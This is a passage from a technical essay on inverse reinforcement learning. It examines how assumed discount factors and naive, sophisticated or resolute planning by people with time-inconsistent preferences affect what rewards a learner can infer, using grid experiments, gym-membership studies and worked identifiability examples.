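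For the estimation error, the proof limits the distance between the true reward function and the nearest one that fits the data, rather than the one the learner infers. With no data, every reward function fits, including the true one, so this distance is zero even though the learner knows nothing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the reward function an algorithm selects may be further from the true one.

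The appendix also derives an error bound that grows with √N, whereas the theorem's bound shrinks with √N. They reply that large errors become less likely as N grows, but the formula already fixes the failure probability at δ, so this does not resolve the discrepancy.

The horizon error is the value lost by planning at γ_L with the demonstrator's true rewards. A learner that fits its rewards at γ_L avoids this loss if it has enough data and a flexible enough reward function, because its two errors cancel, as in the gym example. The bound is best read as a sketch of a possible trade-off, and the case for a shorter horizon depends on the experiments.

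### The grid experiments

Xu and colleagues generated ten random environments for each of four kinds of grid task, all with nine actions per state and a 10 percent chance of a random move. Two kinds had a reward of 1 at goal squares and nothing elsewhere, with 4 goals on a 10 × 10 grid or 6 on a 15 × 15 grid. The other two used 10 × 10 grids where the rewards depended on the colours of ten scattered objects.

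They tested two standard IRL algorithms. Linear programming IRL finds rewards that make each demonstrated action better than the alternatives by a margin. The true discount factor in this test was 0.99. Maximum entropy IRL finds rewards that make the demonstrated paths as probable as possible, assuming that paths with more total reward are exponentially more likely. This method has no discounting, so they varied the number of steps it plans over. The true horizon was 20 steps.

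The amount of data was the number of demonstrated pairs as a percentage of the number of states. This can exceed 100 percent because the same state can appear more than once. Error was the number of states in which the learned policy's action differed from the demonstrator's.

To choose γ_L from the data, they held out 20 percent of the pairs, drew 20 discount factors at random between 0 and 0.99, and inferred a reward function for each from the remaining pairs. They kept the discount factor that gave the fewest mistakes on the held-out pairs. The resulting policies were almost as good as those from an idealised selection that used all the data and checked every state, and better than those learned with a discount factor of 0.99.

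In all four tasks, the best horizon was shorter than the true one for every amount of data. With little data, the number of mistakes first fell as γ_L rose and then climbed steeply. With plenty of data, linear programming IRL made few mistakes even at a very small γ_L, because it could copy the demonstrated action in each state.

The best γ_L was high with very little data, fell sharply as data increased, and then rose, whereas the bound predicts a steady rise. Xu and colleagues suggest that a learner with almost no data needs a long horizon to extend what it has seen to nearby states. This is plausible, but their theorem does not include such an effect.

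Details of the two algorithms may also favour short horizons. The linear programming version treats any undemonstrated state as if nothing followed it. This mistake matters more at a high γ_L, because more of a route's value then lies further ahead. For maximum entropy IRL, the researchers collected new demonstrations at each horizon, keeping the total number of steps constant. Halving the horizon therefore doubled the number of random starting points, so the demonstrations probably covered a wider range of states.

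### Short horizons in human data

The demonstrators in these simulations had a long horizon. With people, a shorter assumed horizon may help simply because it is closer to their actual horizon. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested several horizons on recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The table shows how often the action each method rated most likely was the one the person took, in episodes held out from training.

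| Method | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, full horizon | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| IRL, one short planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| IRL, depth varying with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The single depth was 5 steps for the road crossing and 12 steps, or 2.4 seconds, for the highway. Models using this depth predicted individual actions better than the standard method in both tasks, but on the highway they reproduced the overall frequency of each action slightly less well. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the horizon, because the short-depth models also omit a potential-shaping term that the standard method includes. They also still account for rewards beyond the chosen depth, using a separately learned estimate.

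Behavioural cloning, which predicts actions without inferring rewards, was the most accurate method in both tasks. So IRL with a well-chosen horizon may not be the best option if the only aim is to predict what people will do in familiar situations.

Kim and colleagues also compared the rewards inferred by the standard method with those inferred by the varying-depth method. The correlation was about 0.75 for the road crossing and 0.86 for the highway, not much lower than the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. The choice of horizon apparently changed the inferred rewards only moderately. However, nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so both methods could share the same error.

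Horizons in other studies are not always comparable. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a route-prediction method that limits how many steps it models as noisy choices, in order to save computation. Beyond that horizon, the method assumes the best route to the destination, so later rewards still count in full.

*Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (2024) uses a lower discount factor to limit the effect of sampling error when imitating from a handful of expert recordings. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) report that a shorter planning horizon may also help in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the rewards are given, especially when the agent cannot observe the full state.

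*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) points out, however, that lowering the discount factor is not feasible when the task is long and rewards are sparse. At a discount factor of 0.5, a goal 20 steps away has about a millionth of its full weight. An IRL learner can avoid this by inferring extra rewards along the way, but the demonstrator does not have these rewards.

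### Good imitation with the wrong rewards

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with γ_D = 0.99 walks along a corridor to a goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 in effect adds (0.99 − 0.9)V(s') to each step's reward. Close to the goal, V is nearly 1, so the learner infers a reward of about 0.09 for entering each nearby square.

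If the system plans with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of the demonstrator's 0.99, walking up and down beside the goal forever is worth about 0.9. Entering the goal is worth 1, so the system correctly enters it. At 0.99, walking up and down is worth about 9, so the system never enters the goal.

An experiment that counts wrong actions at γ_P = γ_L would give this learner a perfect score. The sensitivity theorem is about the reward function itself, so the two results differ in almost every respect:

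| | Effective-horizon experiments | Sensitivity theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as error | Actions that differ from the demonstrator's | STARC distance from the true reward function |
| True rewards | Four kinds of grid task | Any reward function, including the worst case |
| Data | A limited number of state–action pairs | The demonstrator's exact policy |
| Planning discount | Same as the assumed one | Any |

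The theorem assumes the exact policy is known, so there is no sampling error, and the theorem does not address whether a shorter horizon could help by reducing it. The experiments did not measure how close the inferred rewards were to the true ones.

Someone who wants to imitate a demonstrator in the same environment should follow the experimental result. They can choose the γ_L that best predicts held-out actions, plan with that same value, and check whether behavioural cloning does better.

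The warning from Skalse and Abate applies to preference elicitation, their main concern, and to any system that will plan with a different discount factor. Accuracy on held-out actions gives little reassurance in these cases, because the learner in the corridor would predict those actions accurately. The selected γ_L also does not estimate the demonstrator's discount factor. In the grid experiments, γ_L fell and then rose as data increased, while γ_D stayed at 0.99.

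When data are scarce and the rewards themselves matter, it may be safer to keep γ_L at the best independent estimate of γ_D and reduce overfitting by penalising large rewards. The original linear programming algorithm has such a penalty. Xu and colleagues removed it to isolate the effect of the horizon, so their experiments do not show whether a shorter horizon works better than the penalty.

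## Three ways to plan when preferences change with time

If a demonstrator discounts exponentially, the best plan at the start remains the best at every later step, so "optimal" has one meaning, and a learner that assumes the wrong γ has one parameter wrong. If the discount function is not exponential, the best plan can change along the way, so the learner's behavioural model also has to specify which plan the demonstrator follows.

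In the gym example with d(t) = 1/(1 + t), joining and then exercising is worth 1 at the start, but once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −1 and going home 0. Skalse and Abate define three planners, who agree on these figures but act differently:

- A resolute planner works out the best plan at the start and holds to it. It buys the membership and exercises, although by then it would rather go home.
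- A naive planner works out the best plan afresh at every step and assumes that it will carry out the rest. It buys the membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated planner works out what it will really do later and chooses the best action given that. It never buys the membership.

These outcomes are worth 1, −1 and 0 under the weights at the start. So a learner cannot predict behaviour from the discount function alone, even if it has the exact function.

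### Spendthrifts and consistent planners

Strotz had already described most of this in 1955. His "spendthrift" is the naive planner, who keeps revising the plan without recognising the pattern. Someone who does recognise it can choose between two strategies. One is precommitment, such as removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz took his own salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, forgoing the interest he could have earned. The other is consistent planning, in which a sophisticated planner chooses the best plan among those they will actually follow.

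Precommitment can lead to the same behaviour as resolute planning, but the resolute planner still has the tempting option and declines it. A learner may be able to distinguish the two, because a person who precommits often accepts some loss to do so.

Strotz also argued that a consistent planner will behave like an exponential discounter, with a constant rate equal to the rate at which the true discount function falls at the present moment. He derived this for spending that varies continuously, and said in a footnote that making a separate choice in each period seemed to be a more complex problem. If the result held in general, a learner could treat every sophisticated demonstrator as an ordinary, rather impatient one.

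An example with separate choices shows that the claim does not carry over. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) compares naive and sophisticated people who discount quasi-hyperbolically with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, so everything in the future counts half. Each person has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday they choose.

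On the first Saturday, the naive person compares missing a film worth 3 now with missing one worth 5 next week, which counts as 2.5, and puts the report off. They put it off again on the next two Saturdays (5 against 4, then 8 against 6.5), so they miss the best film. The sophisticated person foresees that they would put the report off on the third Saturday, so on the second they compare missing a film worth 5 now with missing the one worth 13, which counts as 6.5, and write the report then.

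O'Donoghue and Rabin then give the same person a coupon for just one of the four films. The table shows the Saturday each planner chooses. The resolute row follows from the best plan on the first Saturday and is not theirs.

| Planner | Writes the report | Uses the coupon |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 1st | 4th |
| Resolute | 2nd | 4th |
| Naive | 4th | 3rd |
| Sophisticated | 2nd | 1st |

With the coupon, foresight makes things worse. The sophisticated person knows they would give in on the third Saturday, so they see no point in waiting on the second, and therefore no point in waiting on the first.

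No exponential discounter with these values would write the report on the second Saturday. Preferring the second to the first requires 5γ ≤ 3, so γ is at most 0.6, and preferring it to the third requires 5γ ≤ 8γ², so γ is at least 0.625. An exponential discounter also wouldn't use the coupon on the third Saturday, as the naive person does, because that requires γ to be at least 0.625 and at most 0.615. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out more generally that ordinary choices can reveal inconsistency, in naive people too, even when nobody pays to bind themselves.

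A learner can detect the inconsistency only if it is given the films' values. If it has to infer them, it will conclude that the naive person likes the third film best and the sophisticated person likes the first.

Sophistication can even make present bias look like diligence. In another of their examples, someone with β = 0.5 can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper is worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 otherwise, and the sport they miss by writing is worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. Without present bias, Saturday is best. But the sophisticated person knows that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday. On Friday, writing at once is worth 12/2 − 3 = 3 to them and writing on Sunday is worth (18 − 13)/2 = 2.5, so they write a worse paper a day earlier than would be best.

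### The three value functions

To turn the planners into behavioural models, Skalse and Abate replace the optimal value Q\* with a separate value function for each. Let V(π, n, s) be the expected sum of rewards from following policy π from state s, with each reward weighted as if s were n steps away. The reward i steps after s then has the weight d(n + i). The value of action a in state s is

- resolute: Q_R(s, t, a) = E[ d(t) R(s, a, s') + max_π V(π, t + 1, s') ]
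- naive: Q_N(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + max_π V(π, 1, s') ]
- sophisticated: Q_S(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + V(σ, 1, s') ]

where E is the average over the possible next states s', t is the number of steps since the start, and σ is the sophisticated policy itself. The naive planner assumes that it will follow whichever future policy looks best now, whereas the sophisticated planner uses the policy it will actually follow. In a task that must end after a fixed number of steps, it can find σ by starting with the last choice, where there is no later self to disagree with, and working backwards. (The printed definition of Q_R omits the weight d(t) on the immediate reward, but Skalse and Abate's own examples work only if it is there.)

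The Boltzmann versions choose each action with probability proportional to exp(αQ), using the planner's own Q. With α = 1, the gym example gives:

| Planner | Value of buying | Probability of buying | Value of exercising, as a member | Probability of exercising, as a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 1 | 73% | 2 | 88% |
| Naive | 1 | 73% | −1 | 27% |
| Sophisticated | −1 | 27% | −1 | 27% |

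This sophisticated planner foresees that its preferences will change but not that its choices will be noisy. It values buying as if it would certainly go home afterwards, although as a member it would exercise about one time in four. Agents in Evans and colleagues' model expect their later choices to be noisy, so a sophisticated planner there would value buying at −0.46 and buy 39 percent of the time. Two learners that both assume a sophisticated planner can therefore infer different rewards from the same data.

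Under exponential discounting, the three planners choose the same actions because the best plan never changes. When the naive planner recalculates, it gets the plan it already had. The sophisticated planner predicts that it will follow this plan, and the resolute planner follows it without ever coming to prefer a different one.

The Boltzmann versions differ, however, because Q_R is then γ^t times Q\*. The resolute planner's values therefore shrink as time passes, and its choices become more random. Dividing Q_R by d(t) would remove this effect.

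### Clocks, ties and tasks without end

A resolute planner may need to know how much time has passed since it started. Skalse and Abate show this with a task they call Delay, where the agent chooses between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 3 one step later. The agent starts either at this choice or two steps earlier, with equal probability. With d(t) = 1/(1 + t), an agent that starts at the choice compares 2 with 3/2 and takes the 2. An agent that started two steps earlier still uses its original weights, so it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits for the 3.

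Naive and sophisticated planners take the reward of 2 in both cases. A learner that records only states and actions would observe the resolute planner taking each reward half the time, and would wrongly infer that the planner is indifferent between them when it is actually sticking to a plan.

When a sophisticated planner is indifferent between actions, there can be several sophisticated policies with different values, and so no unique Q_S. Suppose an agent can stop now for a reward of 1/2, or continue to a second choice between 1 at once and 2 a step later. At the second choice, both rewards are worth 1 to the agent, so either action is sophisticated. Seen from the first choice, they are worth 1/2 and 2/3. Continuing is therefore as good as stopping if the agent will take the 1, and better if it will wait for the 2.

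The average of two such policies may not be sophisticated either. If the agent acts at random at the second choice, it values continuing at 7/12, so it should never stop. Skalse and Abate get a unique Q_S by assuming that the agent chooses among tied actions with equal probability. O'Donoghue and Rabin instead assume that an indifferent person acts now.

Tasks with no fixed end can make a sophisticated planner undecided in another way. In a further example from Skalse and Abate, the agent can take a treat worth 1 or give up treats for a reward of 100 in 29 steps. If it takes the treat, it almost always faces the same choice again two steps later. After discounting, the 100 is worth 3.3 now. If the agent expects to give up treats next time, taking one more treat now brings the total to about 4.1, so it takes the treat. If it expects to take treats every time, they are worth only about 3.0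 in total, so it should give them up now. An agent that follows the same rule at every visit therefore has to choose at random.

These values are finite only because each treat has a 1 percent chance of ending the task. If a task never ends, a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 2 at every step both have infinite value, so the formulas cannot rank one above the other. Skalse and Abate show that all values are finite if the task is certain to end eventually under every policy, even without a fixed deadline.

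### What an exponential learner infers

Suppose a learner models each of the three noisy gym-goers as an ordinary Boltzmann-rational agent with γ = 0.9. It is given the true values of α (1), the reward for going home (0) and the reward for the effort of exercising (−16). It infers the other two rewards from the frequencies in the table above.

| | Reward for buying | Reward for the benefits |
|---|---|---|
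| True rewards | −1 | 30 |
| Inferred from the resolute planner | −0.8 | 20 |
| Inferred from the naive planner | +1 | 16.7 |
| Inferred from the sophisticated planner | −1 | 16.7 |

A naive planner who has joined exercises 27 percent of the time, so the learner infers that exercising is worth −1 and that a member's best option is to go home, which is worth 0. It also infers from the frequency of buying that joining is worth 1 overall. Since the best option after joining is worth 0, the learner attributes this value to the purchase itself and infers that the person likes buying memberships. The assumed γ does not affect this calculation, so changing it would not correct the error.

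The learner makes the same mistake when the naive planner's choices contain no noise. A system that planned with these rewards at γ = 0.9 could keep renewing the membership without ever suggesting a workout.

From the sophisticated planner's behaviour, the learner infers the correct fee but a benefit too small to justify the effort. Without noise, it would learn even less, because this planner would never buy and so would never have the chance to exercise. A benefit of 0 would fit that behaviour perfectly. Even if the learner were given the fee and the effort, it would infer that the benefit was at most about 19. The planner looks indifferent to fitness, yet at the start they would pay up to 1 more for a contract that forced them to exercise.

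In the noisy case, assuming γ = 0.5 happens to give the correct benefit of 30 for the sophisticated planner, because the conflict is over a single step of delay and d(1) is 1/2. No single γ gives both the correct fee and the correct benefit for the resolute planner, since the fee is correct at γ = 1 and the benefit at γ = 0.6.

### Are people naive or sophisticated?

How people plan affects which of these errors a learner is likely to make. Demand for commitment is evidence of sophistication, because someone who expects to keep their plan has no reason to bind themselves. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the examples of alcohol clinics, weight-loss camps and Christmas clubs, which help people save for Christmas. They also point out that people repeatedly fail to quit smoking while predicting they will have the willpower tomorrow, and they conclude that people have elements of both sophistication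 and naivety.

A lack of demand for commitment is weaker evidence of naivety. Strotz thought that people avoid binding themselves mainly because they want to keep their options open when their future tastes and opportunities are uncertain. A sophisticated person could refuse a commitment device for this reason.

Comparing predictions with later behaviour is a more direct test, and economists have often used gyms for it. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) covers the contracts and daily attendance of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, customers could buy ten visits for $100 or pay a flat monthly fee, normally $70 to $85. Unsubsidised members on the monthly contract averaged 4.36 visits a month in their first six months and paid $17.27 per visit. Eighty percent of them would have paid less with the ten-visit pass.

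A sophisticated person might choose the flat fee deliberately, because it makes each further visit free and so makes it easier to go. This could explain the price but not the other findings. Health-club users in a survey of 48 people at a shopping mall expected to go 9.5 times in the next month, but the monthly average in the club records was 4.17. Members also waited more than two full months on average between their last visit and cancelling. Those on the monthly contract, which renewed automatically, were 17 percent more likely to stay beyond a year than those on the annual contract, which expired. People who wrongly expect to exercise often and cancel promptly would behave this way.

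However, the people in the mall were not the members whose visits the clubs recorded. DellaVigna and Malmendier also acknowledge that pressure from sales staff could explain most of their findings, and that members may overestimate their future efficiency rather than their future self-control.

In *Can Financial Incentives Help People Trying to Establish New Habits?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues studied 836 new members of a private gym and found them substantially overconfident about how often they would go. The average new member predicted three visits a week, made two in the first week and was down to one a week after eight weeks, according to Quartz's *the surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym*. The researchers randomly offered some members $30, $60 or a $30 item for going at least nine times in six weeks, and gave a control group $30 regardless of attendance. The incentives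 raised attendance only moderately during those weeks and had no effect on later visits.

People can also mispredict their own behavior for reasons other than naivety about present bias. Acland and Levy (2013), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, asked people to predict their attendance before and after an intervention designed to form a gym habit. In their model, people who project their current habits onto the future underestimate how much the intervention will change those habits. This error lowers their predictions of attendance, whereas naivety raises them, so the two errors can partly cancel out.

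DellaVigna and Malmendier conclude that an economist who saw only the gym contracts, and assumed that members had correct expectations, would infer that monthly members went at least twice a week. They actually went about half that often. An IRL learner would make the same mistake if it took someone's choice of membership as evidence of how much they will exercise.

People may also be partly naive, meaning they expect some present bias in future but less than they will have. Evans and colleagues let their model infer whether a demonstrator is naive or sophisticated, but the model has no type in between. In the report-writing example, someone whose β is 0.5 but who expects it to be 0.65 in future acts exactly like a fully naive person and misses the best film. A learner that saw only when each person writes the report could not tell the two apart, but it could if it also asked them how strongly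 they expect to be tempted next week.

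## What inconsistent behaviour leaves undetermined even when the model is right

Suppose the learner knows the demonstrator's discount function, type of planner and α, and has watched for long enough to know the exact probability of every choice. It still cannot recover the reward function, and it lacks information it would need to plan more patiently on the demonstrator's behalf.

Part of the problem is that the learner has more rewards to infer than probabilities to infer them from. The gym example has five rewards, for buying, exercising, the benefits, going home at the start and going home as a member. But the person makes only two real choices, so the learner observes only two probabilities. The same shortage arises in general, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains for exponential discounters. The odds between two actions reveal only the difference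 between their values, so the learner gets one fewer number from each state than the state has actions. If every action in every state has its own reward, the learner is one number short per state, or three short in the gym example.

### Two gym-goers who behave alike

Here are the original gym rewards next to an altered set. As before, d(t) = 1/(1 + t).

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 11.5 |
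| Reward for exercising | −16 | −41 |
| Reward for the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Reward for going home at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for going home as a member | 0 | −25 |
| Member's value of exercising minus going home | −1 | −1 |
| Value of buying to a naive planner | 1 | 1 |
| Value of buying to a sophisticated planner | −1 | −1 |
| Joining and exercising at γ = 0.9 | 8.9 | −1.1 |
| Best plan at γ = 0.9 | join and exercise | go home |

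The altered rewards describe someone who enjoys signing up and then finds membership a burden whatever they do. They add 12.5 to the reward for buying and subtract 25 from both of a member's options, exercising and going home, so the choice between those two is unaffected. When deciding whether to buy, the person discounts that loss by half because it is one step away, so it exactly cancels the extra 12.5. A naive planner therefore behaves the same under either set of rewards, and so does a sophisticated one.

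At γ = 0.9, the loss of 25 counts as 22.5, and joining is worth 10 less than before. A system that learned the altered rewards and planned at 0.9 would advise against joining, while one with the original rewards would advise joining and exercising. The learner has the right model of the person in both cases, and more data from the same gym would not help it choose between the two sets of rewards.

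### Potential shaping for inconsistent planners

Skalse and Abate characterise this ambiguity exactly, in their paper on non-exponential discounting. They consider the Boltzmann versions of the planners, in tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps. Two reward functions produce the same naive behaviour if and only if, for some function Φ of the state,

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for every state and action, where Q₁ and Q₂ are the naive values under the two reward functions. The same holds for sophisticated behaviour with the sophisticated values. These are their Theorems 6 and 7. The proof is short, because an equal shift for all actions in a state is the only change in values that leaves Boltzmann choice probabilities the same.

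This condition generalises ordinary potential shaping, where adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward produces the shift. For non-exponential discounters, a state's value seen from one step earlier is not a fixed multiple of its value on arrival, so a shift in the later value can change the earlier value by an amount that depends on when the rewards come. Skalse and Abate prove that suitable rewards exist for every Φ, but they have to construct them by backward induction, from the last state to the first.

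The gym is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose we want to remove the benefits entirely, lowering their reward from 30 to 0, without changing behaviour:

1. A member values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1. Without the benefits, the reward for exercising must itself be −1.
2. Seen from the start, the original plan to exercise added −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 to the value of buying for a naive planner. With the new rewards, exercising would add −0.5, so the naive planner expects to go home instead, which adds 0. To keep the value of buying at 1, the reward for buying must rise from −1 to 1.
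3. A sophisticated planner always expected to go home after joining, so its reward for buying stays at −1.

An exponential discounter would need no correction at the start. At γ = 0.9, removing benefits of 30 and adding 27 to the reward for exercising leaves the value of joining at 8.9. For a hyperbolic discounter, a trade between effort and benefits that is neutral once they are a member is not neutral one step earlier, when they decide whether to join. The correction then depends on whether the planner expects to exercise, so naive and sophisticated planners need different rewards here.

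The result for the naive planner is worrying. The planner's behaviour fits someone who likes buying memberships, mildly dislikes exercise and gets nothing from it, with the reward for going home still 0 in both places. The learner that wrongly assumed exponential discounting also concluded that the naive planner liked buying memberships. Assuming the right discount function and the right kind of planner allows the true explanation to fit too, but does not rule that conclusion out.

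A preference for small or simple rewards would favour the wrong explanation here, because its rewards of 1, −1 and 0 are much smaller in magnitude overall than −1, −16 and 30. If the system then planned at γ = 0.9, it would recommend joining and going home.

### When the ambiguity matters

None of this affects predictions of the same person's behaviour in the same environment, provided the learner keeps the same discount function and type of planner. Skalse and Abate prove two theorems about what happens when the discount function changes.

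Theorem 8 applies if the two discount functions differ at even one delay that can occur in a task with the given number of states. Then there is an environment where every reward function can be paired with another that produces the same behaviour as the first under one discount function but different behaviour under the other. In this environment, the agent either stops at once or walks down a corridor with no further choices. The second reward function adds x to the reward for stopping and x/d(t) to a reward t steps down the corridor. Both additions are worth x when discounted by d, so they don't change the agent's choice under d.

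For example, hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 and exponential discounting with γ = 0.5 both halve a reward one step away. Two steps away, the weights are 1/3 and 1/4 respectively. Adding 1 to the reward for stopping and 3 to a reward two steps away doesn't change how the hyperbolic discounter compares the two options, but it makes stopping more attractive by 0.25 to the exponential discounter.

Theorem 8 guarantees only that such an environment exists. Theorem 9 covers almost all environments, but it has a stricter condition on the discount functions. They must differ in d(1), the weight of a reward one step away relative to an immediate one, which has weight d(0) = 1. The environment must also be non-trivial, which here means that the agent's choice affects how likely it is to enter some state other than the end of the task. In the gym example, being a member is such a state. A task that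 ends after a single choice between two meals is trivial, and so is a fixed routine in which actions affect the rewards but not what happens next.

The proof of Theorem 9 changes rewards in the same way as the altered gym example. It adds x to every reward for entering a suitable state and subtracts x/d(1) from every reward for leaving it. Only one step separates the two changes, so only d(1) matters. In the gym, x is 12.5 and x/d(1) is 25.

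The weak part of each theorem is that behaviour under the other discount function differs, though the difference could be a tiny change in some probability. The strong part concerns planning at an exponential discount factor γ. In Theorem 9, if d(1) differs from γ, then for every reward function there is another that produces the same observed behaviour but has different optimal policies at γ. A large enough x of the right sign always changes the best action somewhere.

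If the two values of d(1) are equal, Theorem 9 gives no result, but this does not guarantee safety. At γ = 0.5, the best plan is to go home under the original gym rewards, but to join and then go home under the rewards 1, −1 and 0, which fit the naive planner equally well. The learner therefore cannot determine the best plan even when γ matches the person's one-step discount.

### Planning more patiently for someone

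A natural way to help a present-biased person is to infer their rewards with a realistic model of their bias, then optimise those rewards with a constant discount factor. Theorem 9 is an obstacle to this. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter gives a reward one step away the weight βδ, while a system that removes the present bias would plan at γ = δ. βδ equals δ only when β = 1, so the theorem applies whenever there is any present bias to remove.

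Moderate rewards can also mislead the system. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, reversing a choice over a single step required an x more than 100 times the difference in value between the options. Here, moving from d(1) = βδ to γ = δ changes the value of entering the altered state by x(1/β − 1). With β = 0.7 this is about 0.43x, so an x of about 2.3 times the difference is enough. In the gym example, planning at 0.9 instead of with the person's hyperbolic weights changes the value of joining by 0.8x, so any x above about 11.1 reverses the recommendation. The original rewards already range from −16 to 30, so knowing that all rewards are moderate would not rule out such an x.

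The system could act as a resolute planner for a naive person, keeping their discount function and helping them carry out the plan they made at the start. The person and the system then have the same discount function, so neither theorem applies, but the problem remains in the gym example. With the original rewards, exercising after joining is worth 2 more than going home, as valued from the start. With the rewards 1, −1 and 0, it is worth 0.5 less. The naive person buys a membership equally often under both sets of rewards, so the system can't tell from their behaviour whether they bought it intending to exercise, or which plan to help them keep.

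Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL alone can be insufficient to characterise the preferences of people who discount non-exponentially. This is reasonable if "alone" means using choices from one environment, with no other knowledge of the rewards. The learner can still infer something useful from those choices. In the gym example, it can infer that a member prefers going home to exercising by exactly 1 when the choice is immediate. But it can't infer how the value of each option divides into rewards now and rewards later, which a more patient planner needs.

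### Limits of the theorems

The characterisation covers only tasks with a fixed maximum length. No state in such a task can repeat, because the agent could then loop forever. Someone who visits a gym every week is therefore in a new state each week, and the learner must allow for the reward for exercising to differ from week to week. If the learner could assume that the reward is the same every week, fewer reward functions would fit. Allowing states to repeat also breaks the simple construction behind Theorem 9. A naive hyperbolic planner who will enter the membership state one step from now gives the added x a weight of 1/2 and the subtracted 2x a weight of 1/3, so they no longer cancel. Other constructions may work, and the shortage of one number per state suggests that some ambiguity would remain, but Skalse and Abate leave the extension to more general tasks open.

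Skalse and Abate also have no exact characterisation for resolute planners. A resolute planner's values depend on how much time has passed, and shifting them by a different amount at each time leaves its behaviour unchanged. But a reward function cannot depend on time, so there may be no reward function that produces a given set of shifts, as they explain in the appendix. This suggests that resolute behaviour could sometimes reveal more about the rewards than naive or sophisticated behaviour.

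Theorem 9 nevertheless includes resolute planners, though its proof seems to work for them only when the agent enters the altered state on its first step. The gym example meets this condition, and its altered rewards leave a resolute planner's behaviour unchanged too. If the choice to join came one step later, the planner would still use its original weights, and the change in rewards would be worth 12.5/2 − 25/3, or about −2.1, instead of 0.

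A resolute quasi-hyperbolic planner with no choice to make until the second step is a clear exception to the theorem. Every reward its choices affect has weight βδ^t, so the constant β has the same effect as a smaller α, and the planner behaves like an exponential discounter with discount factor δ. A learner that knows β, δ and α can find the best plan at γ = δ, even though d(1) is βδ. The theorem therefore appears too broad for resolute planners, but this exception does not affect its results for naive and sophisticated ones.

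### Further data that would help

The results place no restrictions on the reward function, so one remedy is to learn some of the rewards in another way. Knowing that going home is worth 0 to a member rules out the altered rewards with −25. If the reward for exercising is also known to be −16, the member's choices imply benefits of 30, and the naive planner's choice at the start implies a fee of −1. The exponential learner had the same information and still got the fee wrong, so knowing part of the reward function helps most when the discount function is also right.

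Researchers often assume this kind of knowledge by giving the reward function a known form with only a few unknown parameters, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes. For exponential discounting, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two normalisations, one from econometrics and one from machine learning, that single out one reward function from those that fit the behaviour.

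A normalisation helps only if it is true of the person. Suppose a learner fixes the reward for one action in each state at 0. In the first two states that action is going home, and in the last it is receiving the benefits, which is the only action there. For the naive planner, this leaves exactly one reward function, the misleading one with 1 for buying and −1 for exercising. The learner reaches this answer by assuming that receiving the benefits has no reward.

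Choices about commitment can provide information that ordinary choices don't. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes, for example, that a sophisticated saver may lock up savings to stop a later self from spending them, even if doing so has no immediate benefit.

Suppose the gym offers a contract that obliges the member to exercise, with the same fee and rewards. The sophisticated planner values the contract at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. With α = 1, it would choose the contract over going home 73 percent of the time. If exercising had a reward of −1 and the benefits were 0, the planner would value the contract at −1.5 and choose it only 18 percent of the time.

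If the learner knows that going home is worth 0, it can now recover everything else. Let e be the reward for exercising and b the reward for the benefits. The ordinary membership gives a fee of −1 and e + b/2 = −1, while the contract gives e/2 + b/3 = 2, so b = 30 and e = −16. Without knowing the reward for going home, the learner could not rule out the altered rewards, because the contract is worth 1 under those too.

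The contract reveals less about a naive planner, who values it and the ordinary membership equally because they expect to exercise anyway. If going home is worth 0, this indifference rules out every reward function with benefits below 6. Infinitely many reward functions still fit, but joining and exercising is the best plan under all of them at γ = 0.9, so the learner can give the right advice without knowing the exact rewards.

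Observing the person in several environments can also help if the rewards stay the same. The long paper by Skalse and Abate cites a 2021 result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that combining environments reduces the ambiguity under exponential discounting. For a hyperbolic discounter, a longer delay can help. Suppose new members at a second gym have to wait ten extra steps before they can exercise or go home. With the original rewards, a naive planner values joining at −1 − 16/12 + 30/13, or about −0.03, and joins 49 percent of the time. With the rewards 1, −1 and 0, it still values joining at 1 and joins 73 percent of the time. With the altered rewards of 11.5, −41 and −25, it almost always joins. Observing the second gym is therefore enough to separate these three explanations, which are indistinguishable at the first.

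### When the discount function is also wrong

Skalse and Abate leave open what happens when the learner assumes the wrong discount function for a non-exponential demonstrator. Their results do imply that a wrong assumption cannot remove the ambiguity, because two reward functions that produce the same behaviour give every learner the same data, whatever it assumes about discounting. The theorems do not bound how much further error the wrong assumption adds.

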